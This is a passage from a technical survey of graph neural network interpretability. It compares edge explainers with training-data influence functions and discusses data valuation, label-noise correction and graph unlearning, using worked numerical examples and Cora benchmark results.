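The interaction arises because the link supplies t with a feature of 1 multiplied by $w$. This contributes 1.31 in the original network and 1.75 in the retrained one, so cutting the link removes 0.44 more after retraining. Without the interaction, the two effects would add up to +0.02, which has the wrong sign.

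There is no single correct way to assign the interaction to one effect or the other. Cutting the link first gives −1.31 for the cut and +0.88 for the retraining. Retraining first gives +1.33 for the retraining and −1.75 for the cut. The Shapley value averages over both orders, which gives −1.53 for message propagation (the cut) and +1.11 for the parameter shift (the retraining).

Each kind of score also gives the same value to some edges that the other scores differently. Nodes a and c send t identical messages, so a fixed-parameter explainer has no basis for scoring a–t and t–c differently, although their total effects are −0.42 and −1.31. An influence function gives a–t and a–d the same score because deleting either edge lowers the sum at a by 1.

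The direction of the messages helps explain the opposite signs. Message passing implements an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and an explainer may score them separately, as Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* The arc from a to t brings a's feature into the prediction for t, while the arc from t to a brings t's feature into a training example. In this one-layer network, blocking only the arc into t produces the whole message-propagation effect, and blocking only the arc into a produces the whole parameter-shift effect. With more layers, messages can pass through both arcs on their way to the same node, so the two effects can no longer be separated by direction.

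### Why the influence function underestimates the shift

For a–d, retraining raises $w$ by 0.44, from 1.31 to 1.75. The influence function predicts a rise of only 0.27. The calculation needs the gradient of a's loss, $s_a(w s_a - 3)$, before and after the deletion, with $w$ still at 17/13:

- Before the deletion, $s_a=3$ and the gradient is $3(3.92-3)=2.77$.
- After the deletion, $s_a=2$ and the gradient is $2(2.62-3)=-0.77$.

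The gradient changes by −3.54. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removes the factor $1/N$, so the Hessian is $3^2+2^2=13$. The estimated change in $w$ is therefore $3.54/13=0.27$.

The influence function uses exact gradients, but its Hessian, 13, comes from the original training problem. After the deletion, the Hessian is $2^2+2^2=8$, so the true change is $3.54/8=0.44$. Dividing by 13 instead makes the estimate 8/13 of the correct size. For the prediction at t, the influence function gives +0.82 instead of +1.33.

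Without damping, the formula of Heo and colleagues gives the same parameter estimate in this example. For a–t, it adds the message-propagation effect of −1.31 to the estimated shift of +0.82 and predicts a total of −0.49. This is close to the true total of −0.42 only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The formula understates the parameter shift by 0.51 and omits an interaction of −0.44.

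The estimate also depends on how the edge is gradually deleted. Both influence functions gradually replace a's old loss with its new one. Gradually lowering the weight of a–d from 1 to 0 also ends at $w=1.75$, but the initial slope is different, and extrapolating from it predicts a rise of 0.37. Heo and colleagues' formula combines both methods, since its message-propagation term lowers the edge's weight while its parameter term replaces losses.

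### Edges outside the computation graph

The edge a–d lies outside the computation graph of t, which in a one-layer network contains only t, its neighbours and the edges to them. Ying and colleagues leave such edges out of their search because edges outside the computation graph can't affect a fixed model's output. But the model was trained on the whole graph, so a–d can affect t's prediction through the learned weights. Deleting a–d changes that prediction slightly more than deleting either of t's own edges does.

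Messages travel only a few steps, but every node uses the same parameters, so an edge used in training can affect predictions for nodes its messages never reach. Node b is the clearest example because it has no edges. An explanation of its prediction that holds the parameters fixed can't include an edge, but training without edge a–d raises that prediction from 2.62 to 3.50.

With plain sums, an edge can have a message-propagation effect on t only if it is in t's computation graph, and a parameter-shift effect only if it is in the computation graph of a labelled training node.

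Degree normalisation makes both boundaries less sharp, because an edge can then change a node's sum without carrying a message to that node. If the example used GCN weights instead of plain sums, training would give $w=2.18$ and a prediction of 2.34 for t. Deleting a–d would then leave a with one link instead of two, which would raise the weight of a's feature in t's sum from 0.33 to 0.41. With $w$ fixed, t's prediction would rise by 0.16. This message-propagation effect is larger than the parameter-shift effect of 0.05, even though a–d carries no message to t. Deleting t–c would likewise change t's weight in a's sum and lower the trained $w$ from 2.18 to 2.15.

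Whether an explainer registers this effect depends on how it removes edges. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish structural deletion, which removes an edge and recalculates the weights of the others, from message suppression, which blocks the edge's message and leaves all the weights alone. They prove that the two give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a message of zero doesn't change the combined message.
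- The weights of the remaining edges don't depend on which other edges exist.

Plain sums meet both conditions, so the original example didn't have to specify the kind of removal. GCNs and attention networks violate the condition on weights. Averaging the messages violates the condition on zeros, because a zero still counts in the average. Di Mauro and colleagues tried every set of deletions on a small irregular graph, using untrained networks. The networks' raw outputs under the two kinds of removal differed by at most 0.61 for a GCN, 0.72 for an attention network, 0.41 for averaging and zero for sums.

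PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for GNNs, applies GNNExplainer's mask to messages after normalisation. This is message suppression, so the mask can't capture a–d's effect on the weights in t's sum. The influence function of Chen and colleagues recalculates those weights after each deletion. Part of a disagreement between the two methods could therefore come from how they remove the edge rather than from retraining.

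Di Mauro and colleagues also compared structural deletion with message suppression in trained networks, using 11 combinations of a graph-classification dataset with a GCN or an attention network. They ranked the edges with the PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer and removed up to half of them, starting from the top. In seven combinations, the average drop in the output differed clearly between the two kinds of removal. All these comparisons kept the parameters fixed. Anyone comparing an explainer with an influence function should first check that both remove edges in the same way.

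### Missing from training, prediction or both

The table for a–t has three cells in which the edge is missing at some stage, and each corresponds to a different real situation. If the link disappears after training, the trained network runs without it and predicts 2.62. If the link had never existed, the prediction would be 3.50. If the link appears only after training, the network learns without it but uses it for the prediction, giving 5.25.

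People who ask what would have happened "without this link" usually mean if the link had never existed. Neither kind of score gives that answer for the edge a–t. The fixed-parameter effect has the right sign but is three times too large, and the parameter-shift effect has the wrong sign.

Experiments on influence differ in the same way. When Chen and colleagues removed harmful edges from the training graph to improve SGC, they kept the test set unchanged. This suggests that they restored the edges for the predictions, as in the 5.25 cell, but it could mean only that they tested on the same papers. Heo and colleagues trained and tested on the edited graph, as in the 3.50 cell. Even if both methods were perfectly accurate, they could select different edges for removal.

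The problem largely disappears when the training and test graphs are separate, as with molecules, because no bond is both in the training data and in the molecule being classified. GNNExplainer might highlight an NO₂ group in a toxic test molecule, while an influence function might identify training molecules that led the network to associate such groups with toxicity. The two results could support the same account of the prediction, but no bond would get a score from both methods.

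### How the two effects compare on Cora

The example has only two training nodes, so each edge affects training far more than it would in most real graphs. Heo and colleagues compared the message-propagation and parameter-shift effects on Cora with a four-layer GCN. They report that the two effects had a low correlation and comparable magnitudes for over-squashing, Dirichlet energy and validation loss. They conclude that predicting the result of an edge edit requires estimating both effects.

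When the correlation is low, the two effects can have opposite signs for many edges. If they were normally distributed around zero, they would have opposite signs for 44% of edges at a correlation of 0.2, and for a third of edges even at 0.5. These figures are illustrative, because the text describes the correlation as low without giving a coefficient, and real influence scores aren't normally distributed. Chen and colleagues found that a small proportion of edges had most of the influence, so a few edges could largely determine the correlation.

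The finding about magnitudes needs more caution because the comparison uses the two terms of the chain-rule formula, not the results of retraining, and the size of the parameter-shift term depends on the damping. Heo and colleagues chose the damping from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. A higher value would generally shrink the estimated parameter shift without changing the message-propagation term.

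The effects of message propagation and retraining can also be similar in size across the whole graph but very different for one prediction. Suppose the five-node example had 99 more pairs of training nodes elsewhere in the graph, with the same sums and labels as a and b. The trained $w$ would still be 17/13. Deleting a–t would still lower the prediction for t by 1.31 through message propagation, but retraining would now raise it by only 0.008. The small rise in $w$ would affect every other node too. If 500 other nodes had the same sum as t, retraining would raise their predictions by about 4.1 in total, more than the 1.31 that t loses.

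An explainer deals with a single prediction, and removing a nearby edge may affect that prediction much more than a small shift in the parameters does. Validation loss on Cora combines 500 predictions, and a parameter shift affects nearly all of them. The measurements by Heo and colleagues therefore support the claim that edges can have two distinct effects, but they don't show how often an explanation of one paper's label would conflict with that paper's influence scores.

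The same method can also give an edge opposite scores for different outputs. For example, Heo and colleagues apply their influence function to a graph made of two dense clusters with a few edges between them. These connecting edges reduce over-squashing because they let distant information through, but they increase over-smoothing because they make the two clusters' representations more alike. The influence function therefore rates them as helpful by one measure and harmful by the other. A fair comparison between an explainer and an influence function has to use the same output for both.

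### Comparing GNNExplainer's masks with influence

The Cora comparison uses edge gradients, not GNNExplainer's masks. A rule from He, Mishne and colleagues partly links the two by scoring an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. For one paper in Cora and a two-layer GCN, the rule's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.957 with GNNExplainer's mask.

That figure is high partly because neither set of scores contains negative numbers. If 80% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask that gave every edge the same weight would reach 0.89. The size of the gradient also has little effect on the masks, while the Cora correlation depends on it. Masks and influence scores are probably only weakly related, but the evidence for this is indirect.

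No published study seems to have compared GNNExplainer's masks with training-data influence for the same edges and the same prediction. *GInX-Eval* comes closest to combining explainer scores with further training. On four real datasets, its score, which measures the loss of accuracy after fine-tuning, rose by at most 30%, even with up to 90% of the edges deleted. On artificial datasets, removing many edges reduced the network's accuracy to chance. *GInX-Eval* suggests that node and edge features may matter more than the graph's structure on some of the real datasets.

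Those results show that a network can often perform well without its supposedly important edges once it has adapted to their absence, but the results don't measure the influence of any single edge.

A direct comparison would be quick for SGC on Cora. At the speeds reported by Chen et al. and Nerini et al., retraining the model once for every edge would take about six minutes, and running GNNExplainer for all 1,000 test papers would take about 15 minutes. Each retrained model gives the parameter-shift effect on every test paper, without influence-function error or random-seed noise.

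## What are training nodes worth when many are removed together?

Retraining the model without one edge or node at a time shows what each contributes while all the others stay in place. These separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing several together. If two training papers carry the same information, the model can lose either one without much harm, so each scores near zero, but losing both may make its predictions much worse.

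### Two redundant papers

Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart and can train on three labelled papers. Papers a and b belong to the first class and are nearly identical, while c is the only example of the second. Half of the validation papers belong to each class, so a model trained on at most one class gets 50% right.

| Training papers | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, or any single paper | 50% |
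| a and b | 50% |
| a and c | 80% |
| b and c | 80% |
| a, b and c | 82% |

Removing a from the full set costs 2 points, and so does removing b. Removing both costs 32.

The Shapley value averages a paper's contribution over the six orders in which the three papers could join. Paper a adds 30 points if it joins second, after c, and 2 points in each of the two orders where it joins last. It adds nothing in the other three, so its value is 34/6, or about 5.7. The Banzhaf value instead gives equal weight to every group that a could join. There are four such groups: no papers, b alone, c alone, and b and c together. Paper a adds 0, 0, 30 and 2 points to them, so its Banzhaf value is 8.

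| Paper | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5.7 | 8 |
| b | 2 | 5.7 | 8 |
| c | 32 | 20.7 | 23 |

Both averages give a and b more credit than leave-one-out does, because they include cases where the twin is missing. But neither predicts the effect of removing the pair, which is 32. The Shapley values of a and b add up to only 11.3, because Shapley values divide the total gain among all three papers and c is essential to that gain.

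Researchers call this kind of scoring data valuation, and they call the Shapley version data Shapley. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, describe many of the methods with one quantity. Let $U(S)$ be the utility of a training set $S$, such as the validation accuracy it leads to, and let $\Delta_k(i)$ be the average of

$$U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)$$

over all groups $S$ of $k-1$ other examples. With $n$ examples, leave-one-out uses only $\Delta_n(i)$, the contribution to an otherwise complete dataset. Data Shapley takes the plain average of $\Delta_1(i)$ to $\Delta_n(i)$. For paper a, the three numbers are 0, 15 and 2.

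Jiang and colleagues tested eleven data valuation methods on tables, text and images. When they mislabeled some training examples, leave-one-out and influence functions found those examples about as well as random scores did, while data Shapley did better. No method was best on every task.

### Why data Shapley fits graphs badly

An unlabelled node can affect training only through a path to a labelled one. Suppose that paper u reaches the labelled paper q only through paper w. If u joins the training set before either w or q, its marginal contribution is zero. In a random order, u comes after both only a third of the time. Evaluating the other two thirds of the orders takes as much computation but gives no information about u's value.

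Chi, Jin and colleagues (2024) add in *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* that data Shapley treats each node as a single player, although one node may affect several labelled nodes in different ways.

Their method, PC-Winter, splits each node into copies. For every labelled node, it draws a tree with that node at the top, its neighbours below, and their neighbours below that. A paper that appears in several trees, or several times in one tree, becomes a separate player each time. PC-Winter then restricts the order in which the players may join:

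- **Precedence constraint:** a player joins only after every player above it in its tree.
- **Level constraint:** a player and everything below it join in one unbroken run.

The level constraint comes from the Winter value, a 1989 extension of the Shapley value to games in which players belong to nested groups. For example, take two labelled papers, q and r. Paper q has neighbours w and x, w has a further neighbour u, and r has one neighbour, y. Ignoring steps that turn back, there are six players and 720 possible orders, of which four satisfy both constraints:

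- q, w, u, x, r, y
- q, x, w, u, r, y
- r, y, q, w, u, x
- r, y, q, x, w, u

In all four, u joins after its path to q is complete. Chi and colleagues prove that the permitted orders are exactly those in which a depth-first search visits the trees, so a program can generate them directly instead of checking random ones.

A player's PC-Winter value is its average contribution over the permitted orders, and a node's value is the sum of its copies' values. The same calculation gives each edge a value, because every player below the top of a tree corresponds to the edge joining it to the player above.

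Measuring each contribution requires training a model, and the method uses SGC to reduce the computation this takes. One order on Cora takes 2,241 trainings. Chi and colleagues reduce this to 756 by assuming that a neighbour that joins late contributes nothing, since a GNN that already has several neighbours gains little from another. The values for Cora settled after 325 orders, or about 246,000 trainings with this assumption. For the Amazon graph of computer products, a single order takes 317,959 trainings without the assumption and 12,139 with it.

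### Dropping the most valuable nodes

To test the values, Chi and colleagues removed nodes one by one, starting with the most valuable, and retrained a two-layer GNN after each removal. If the ranking is good, test accuracy should fall quickly. This tests group removal because each node is removed from a graph that has already lost all the nodes ranked above it.

The experiments use six graphs, each split into separate training, validation and test graphs. A training node can't send messages to a test node, so its value reflects only its effect on the model's parameters. Unlabelled nodes are ranked separately because otherwise nearly all the labelled nodes would be removed first, and the model couldn't learn anything.

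Removing the unlabelled nodes that PC-Winter ranked highest consistently caused the largest drop in accuracy, especially over the first 10% to 20% of removals. Data Shapley was usually second. Accuracy rose again near the end, when only nodes with negative values were left. PC-Winter's advantage was smaller for labelled nodes. It beat data Shapley on PubMed and the Amazon graph of photographic goods, and roughly matched it on Cora, CiteSeer and a graph of physics authors. When Chi and colleagues lifted either constraint, the ranking of nodes got worse.

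A second experiment started with all the training nodes but no edges, then added the edges in order of value. On Cora, 8% of the edges matched the accuracy of the full graph, and 10% gave an accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 71.3% for all the edges. Adding edges in order of their leave-one-out scores improved accuracy only gradually, much like adding them in random order. Most of Cora's edges therefore seem redundant for training, which leave-one-out can't detect because it always measures an edge's effect with nearly all the others present. The edge comparison didn't include Data Shapley.

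### Valuing every node in a shared graph

Antonelli and Bojchevski studied the transductive case, where the training graph also contains the test nodes. They compared leave-one-out, data Shapley, PC-Winter and two methods that hadn't been tried on graphs, using SGC, GCN and graph attention networks. The experiments took more than 2,500 hours of computing.

For each subset of nodes, they removed the other nodes, trained a network on what was left, and measured its performance in two ways. For the "learning signal", they restored the missing nodes when making predictions, which isolates those nodes' effect on the parameters. For the "overall signal", they left them out. In the five-node example, these would correspond to the predictions of 5.25 and 3.50, respectively, for the edge a–t.

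The most influential nodes were mostly training nodes, although these make up only about 5% of Cora ML, a citation graph related to Cora, with 2,810 papers. But some unlabelled test papers, usually ones linked to training papers of their own class, were more influential than many training papers. This greater influence appeared even for the learning signal, so these test papers must have acted through the parameters, by changing the representations from which the network learned.

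Training nodes generally helped predictions for their own class and hurt predictions for other classes. Nodes in large classes had less effect, which Antonelli and Bojchevski attribute to redundancy, since many other nodes can play the same role. In two small graphs of web pages where links mostly join different classes, nodes still helped their own class but hurt other classes less.

For each node in Cora ML, the study searched for the smallest set of nodes whose removal makes the network misclassify it. For more than half of the nodes, the search found a set of at most 15, about 0.5% of the graph. The true minimum may be smaller, because there are too many possible sets to test them all.

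For the two new methods, the learning and overall signals ranked mostly the same nodes at the top. This is compatible with the low correlation that Heo and colleagues found between the parameter-shift and message-propagation effects of edges, because the overall signal includes the effect on the parameters. These rankings also average over predictions for the whole graph, which gives small parameter shifts more weight.

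### Predicting the utility of unseen subsets

The two new methods were datamodels and a weighted version of the Banzhaf value. A datamodel is a surrogate, a simple model that predicts how well a network would perform if someone trained it on a given subset $S$:

$$\hat U(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

To fit the linear model, one trains networks on many random subsets of the training nodes, records each subset's utility, and regresses utility on which nodes were present. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the value of node $i$. If each node has a 50% chance of being in a subset and the regression has no penalty, the coefficients equal the Banzhaf values.

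The Banzhaf method skips the regression. It takes the average utility of the subsets that contain $i$ and subtracts the average utility of those that don't:

$$\phi(i)=\operatorname{mean}_{S\ni i}U(S)-\operatorname{mean}_{S\not\ni i}U(S).$$

So both methods use every trained network to score every node. Antonelli and Bojchevski trained on 50,000 subsets and included each node with a probability of 0.1, so about 5,000 subsets contained any given node and 45,000 didn't. Data Shapley was given the same number of training runs, but each run updates only the score of the node just added. With the appendix's settings, that gives about 71 orderings for Cora ML, each covering a quarter of the nodes, or about 18 measurements per node.

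Removing the nodes ranked highest by datamodels or the weighted Banzhaf value consistently caused the steepest falls in accuracy. An improved version of PC-Winter did worse but still beat data Shapley. On larger graphs, leave-one-out and data Shapley did no better than random scores or a count of each node's links. The fixed budget of 50,000 trainings was about a fifth of what PC-Winter had needed for its values to settle on Cora. The study is therefore good evidence that reusing samples helps when computing time is limited, but weaker evidence that the Winter value itself is the wrong thing to estimate.

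The small groups at the start of each order also make Data Shapley's rankings worse, because these groups form graphs with few or no useful links. The rankings improved when Antonelli and Bojchevski added a random 10% of the nodes to every group as context.

When each of the 140 labelled papers is included with a probability of 0.1, a subset contains about 14 of them, or two per class. Most of a paper's substitutes are then missing, so redundancy hides much less of its value. But that value describes what the paper would add to a small fraction of the graph, which may differ from what it adds to the whole. When the test subsets contained a larger share of the nodes than the subsets used for fitting, the datamodels' predictions got worse, while the weighted Banzhaf values were less affected.

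A linear surrogate also can't represent redundancy, because the loss it predicts for removing a group is always the sum of the members' values. For the three papers above, the best linear fit has an intercept of 42 and the Banzhaf values as coefficients. It predicts an accuracy of 81% with all three papers and 65% without a and b, which underestimates the loss from removing both (16 points instead of 32). It also overestimates the loss from removing only a or only b (8 points instead of 2).

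The graph study and the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues report conflicting results for the Banzhaf value. In the benchmark, it detected wrong labels no better than chance. In the graph study, Antonelli and Bojchevski corrupted 14 of the 140 labels in Cora ML, and the weighted version ranked the mislabelled training papers near the top. Jiang and colleagues trained 1,000 models for 1,000 examples and scored each example by its effect on general accuracy. Antonelli and Bojchevski trained 50 times as many models and scored each paper by its effect on the network's prediction for that same paper, which is a more direct sign that the network has memorised a wrong label. Either difference could explain the conflict.

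### Groups of edges

Influence functions can avoid the thousands of training runs, but groups are a problem for them too. Chen and colleagues ranked edges by their separate influences and then removed them cumulatively, starting with the most harmful. They kept the same ranking throughout, although each removal can change the influence of the remaining edges.

*RGE* argues that this goes wrong when several edges meet at the same training node. Removing them all may do damage, even if each edge looks harmful alone. In the earlier five-node example, edges a–d and a–t both end at training node a. Deleting either edge raises the parameter $w$ from 1.31 to 1.75, and deleting both raises it to 2.20. Suppose the validation nodes are elsewhere in the graph and $w=1.75$ fits them perfectly. Each edge then looks harmful, because removing it alone gives a perfect fit. But removing both leaves $w$ 0.45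 too high, slightly worse than the original 0.44 too low.

To address this, *RGE* (2023) favors removing edges that don't interfere with one another. It reports that this consistently beat existing methods on several benchmark datasets.

When Heo and colleagues inserted 100 edges at once, the changes predicted by their influence function had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual changes, compared with up to 0.95 for single edits on Cora. Influence estimates can therefore still rank large edits fairly well, but they may be too small, as Chen and colleagues found for random groups of deleted edges. Random groups may also be easier to estimate than the groups people want to remove in practice. A list of the most harmful edges could easily include several that touch the same training paper, which is rare for random edges in Cora.

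### Valuing the neighbours of test nodes

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) also study data valuation in *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation*, but for a trained network whose parameters stay fixed. The players are the test nodes' neighbours, up to as many steps away as the network has layers. A neighbour's value is its average contribution to accuracy on those test nodes, over all orders of adding neighbours that keep the growing graph connected. The method needs only the precedence constraint, because it has no separate trees for labelled nodes.

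In practice, the test nodes are unlabelled, so the method (SGUL) learns to predict the network's accuracy on them. It uses quantities that don't require labels, such as the similarity of linked nodes, their distance from the training data, and the network's confidence in its predictions. SGUL learns how these quantities relate to accuracy on a validation graph, which has labels, and applies that relationship to the test graph.

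SGUL fits the Shapley values directly, rather than learning to predict the accuracy for each group of neighbours and then calculating Shapley values from the predictions. If the predicted accuracy is a weighted sum of the inputs, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the inputs' own Shapley values. One can therefore calculate the inputs' Shapley values first, then choose the weights that best reproduce the true Shapley values on the validation graph. Chi and colleagues report that SGUL consistently beat the alternatives in inductive and transductive experiments.

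SGUL relies on confidence, so if a neighbour makes the network more certain of a wrong class, SGUL may count that as a gain in accuracy unless its other inputs reveal the mistake.

Despite its name, SGUL belongs with the fixed-parameter explainers. It is most similar to SubgraphX, which also applies Shapley values to parts of the input but scores them by the probability of one prediction instead of accuracy over many nodes. Antonelli and Bojchevski also distinguish valuation at prediction time from their own work, which trains a new network for every subset. If a test paper's neighbour was never in the training graph, SGUL could assign it a high value while PC-Winter assigns it none.

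## Which tasks call for which kind of answer?

Which method to use depends mostly on what someone can do with the answer. A loan applicant can change their own circumstances but not the bank's training data, so they need to know how the network used their information. The bank's engineers can change the training data, so they also need to know what the network learned from it.

### Explaining one decision

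The network rejected Alice, the applicant from the artificial loan dataset, because she had three links to other people instead of four. A fixed-parameter explainer examines the same trained network that rejected her. From influence scores, Alice would learn which other customers' records had shaped the network's parameters, but she can't change those records, and showing them to her could violate the other customers' privacy.

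GNNExplainer could show Alice which of her details were enough for the network to reject her. A counterfactual input edit would show that one more link would have got her approved, which is more useful if she plans to apply again. But if the bank retrains the network before her next application, the extra link may no longer be enough.

A chemist who wants to know which group of atoms led a network to classify a new molecule as toxic also needs a fixed-parameter explainer. The molecule's bonds weren't in the training data, so they have no training-data influence. Input×Gradient is a sensible first choice, since it ranked edges much better than GNNExplainer in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues.

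The chemist can then compare the result with existing knowledge of toxicity and check whether the highlighted group is rarer in harmless molecules. The carbon rings that GNNExplainer highlighted in the 2019 experiments would fail this check.

Agreement with chemistry doesn't prove that the network relies on the group, so the chemist should also check that deleting the group lowers the output more than random deletions of the same size. If the network relies on something chemically irrelevant, the explanation has revealed a fault in the network, and the next step is to look for its cause in the training data.

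### Finding wrong labels

Training-data influence suits this kind of repair because a wrong label does its damage through the parameters. Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, use it to find and correct wrong labels with the help of a few nodes whose labels are known to be right. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a GCN on the noisy labels.
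2. For every training node and every clean node, estimate how removing the training node would change the loss on the clean one, using the formula of Chen and colleagues.
3. Flag a training node if removing it should reduce the total loss on the clean nodes by more than a set threshold. Another version flags it if removal should help more than a set share of the clean nodes, such as 55%.
4. Give each flagged node the class that the GCN considers most probable apart from its current label, then train a second GCN on the corrected data.

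In the Cora experiments, the training set contained about 1,200 papers instead of the usual 140, and 50 other papers served as the clean set. Kumar and Hemachandra corrupted the training labels in two ways. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any of the other classes at random, while pairwise noise always confuses a class with the same other class. The table shows the test accuracy of an ordinary GCN and of the version of DeGLIF that uses total loss:

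| Share of wrong labels | GCN, symmetric | DeGLIF, symmetric | GCN, pairwise | DeGLIF, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.5 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| 30% | 76.5 | 84.3 | 72.7 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 59.1 | 80.5 | 43.7 | 51.8 |

DeGLIF hardly helps when 10% of the labels are wrong, but it prevents most of the damage from symmetric noise at higher levels. Pairwise noise at 50% is much harder, because a paper is then as likely to have the wrong class as the right one. DeGLIF beat the best competing method for noisy labels by 0.1 to 4.8 points in these six cases, and in five of them that lead was smaller than its lead over the GCN. Some of its lead over the competing method may come from the 50 clean labels, since many existing methods weren't designed to use any.

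When DeGLIF found a wrong label under symmetric noise, its relabelling rule chose the true class 79% of the time if 10% of the labels were wrong, and 58% of the time if half were. A random choice among the other six classes would be right 17% of the time. But the rule never keeps the current label, so any correctly labelled paper that DeGLIF flags gets a wrong one. This is probably why higher thresholds worked better when there was little noise.

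DeGLIF also estimates the effect of removing the whole node, including its links. A paper with a correct label could therefore look harmful because of a misleading citation. Estimating the effect of dropping only the paper's loss term would test its label more directly.

DeGLIF took 68 seconds on Cora, while the competing methods that Kumar and Hemachandra timed took 5 to 25 seconds. The extra time matters little for a one-time repair, and someone could also read the flagged papers before changing any labels.

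### Removing harmful edges

Influence can also identify edges that make a network worse. Chen and colleagues ranked edges by their estimated effect on the validation loss, deleted the most harmful ones and retrained SGC. Heo and colleagues did much the same with a GCN and also tried random deletions. The table shows test accuracy:

| Dataset | SGC | SGC, harmful edges removed | GCN | GCN, random deletions | GCN, influence-based edits |
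|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| CiteSeer | 71.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| PubMed | 78.9 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

These gains are small. One point on Cora is ten of the 1,000 test papers, and Chen and colleagues describe their improvement as marginal. For the GCN, only the gain on Cora is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The gain was 0.3 points on CiteSeer, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 0.8 points on PubMed, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

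Both studies ranked the edits using the validation loss, then chose the number of edits that gave the highest validation accuracy. They therefore used the 500 validation labels twice, while the networks trained on at most 140 labels. Anyone with that many spare labels could also add some to the training set, which might well help more than deleting edges.

The same scores can also be used to find deletions that harm a model. When Chen and colleagues used them to choose 5% of Cora's edges to remove, a GCN's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 72.8%.

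### Deleting a person's data from a trained network

Suppose someone closes their account on a social network and asks the company to delete their data, as European data-protection law allows. The company can remove the person's node and links from the graph, so that the GNN no longer receives them as input, but the GNN's parameters still reflect training on them. Removing their effect on a trained GNN is called graph unlearning. *OpenGU* (Fan, Ai and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a model as close as possible to one retrained from scratch on the remaining data.

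Some unlearning methods leave the parameters unchanged anyway. *Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026) describes Unlink to Unlearn, which blocks the deleted edge's messages when the network makes a prediction. In the earlier five-node example, blocking the edge a–t gives a prediction of 2.62 for t, while a network trained without the edge would predict 3.50. The difference of 0.88 comes entirely from the edge's effect on the parameters during training.

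*GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the parameter change $\Delta\theta$ with the same edge-removal formula as for SGC, applied to all the deleted edges at once. It adds this influence estimate to the parameters and keeps the result as the new network, whereas an influence analysis would use $\Delta\theta$ to score the edges and leave the network unchanged. In the five-node example, the update raises $w$ from 1.31 to 1.58, and the prediction for t without the edge becomes 3.16. That closes a little over 60% of the gap between masking and retraining.

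Wu and colleagues tested GIF by deleting 5% of the edges from three graphs. The third, CS, links 18,333 authors who have written papers together. These are the results for a two-layer GCN:

| Dataset | F1, retraining | F1, GIF | Seconds, retraining | Seconds, GIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.821 | 0.822 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| CiteSeer | 0.732 | 0.693 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| CS | 0.913 | 0.914 | 56.0 | 0.26 |

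GIF was 40 to 215 times as fast as retraining and about as accurate on two of the graphs. But high accuracy doesn't show that the removed data has stopped affecting the network because, as Wu and colleagues warn, an unlearning method could stay accurate just by changing the parameters very little. GIF could do this by accident, because it computes the update in 100 iterations. With a step size of 0.001, those iterations cover less than 10% of the required change in a direction where the curvature is 1.

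Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They added misleading edges between papers of different classes to Cora, trained networks on the corrupted graph, and used GIF to unlearn the added edges. As the number of added edges grew, a GCN's F1 score without unlearning fell from 0.819 to 0.760. An ordinary influence function, which ignores the effect on neighbouring nodes, raised the scores by 5% to 10%, and GIF did another 2.1% to 4.7% better. These gains are good evidence that the update moves the parameters in a helpful direction, but the test doesn't show whether someone could still detect the deleted edges.

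### Do such updates remove the information?

D'Angelo and colleagues show that accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting. They deleted half of the edges from several graphs and retrained a GCN each time. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on a graph of Amazon computer products, 2.9 on one of photographic goods, and 0.2 on DBLP, a citation graph. With drops this small, a network that has forgotten none of the deleted edges can score about as well as one that has forgotten them all. The finding also helps explain why deleting harmful edges brings such small gains.

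Their benchmark of 15 unlearning methods uses attacks instead. The attacker has the updated network and the remaining graph, and tries to distinguish deleted edges from pairs of nodes that were never linked. Even against a properly retrained network, the attacker's AUC might be above 0.5, because linked papers tend to have similar words, which the attacker can use. The score should therefore be compared with a retrained network's score, not just with 0.5.

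Membership-inference attacks can also give false reassurance. *GraphToxin* (2025) tested one that tries to tell whether a node was in the training data from how much the network's outputs change after unlearning. Retrained networks were consistently easier to attack than approximately updated ones, which makes sense because retraining can change the outputs more. A network left unchanged would pass the test perfectly. The approximate methods often passed, especially on Cora and a graph of photographic goods, but an attacker could still reconstruct the deleted parts of the graph. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes an attack specifically for networks that have gone through unlearning.

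The evidence on GIF itself is less direct. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) warns that attackers may still recover some information after updates of this kind. In its experiments, attacks on existing unlearning methods became more accurate as the share of deleted nodes grew. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) reports that GIF's performance quickly fell behind retraining as the deleted share of Cora and CiteSeer rose from 10% to 40%. But Wu and colleagues had found GIF comparable to retraining when they deleted 10% to 50% of the nodes or features. Both 2025 papers propose rival methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

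Even so, no result here shows that GIF reliably removes the information, and its estimates for non-linear networks were poor in the tests by Heo and colleagues. Retraining is safer when time and computing power allow, and it took less than a minute on the three graphs above. For larger graphs, some methods offer a mathematical guarantee. CEU, for example, adds random noise to the update to hide any information the approximation fails to remove. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about the network, and two of the certified methods in the benchmark by D'Angelo and colleagues work only for linear models such as SGC.

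### Tracing one wrong prediction

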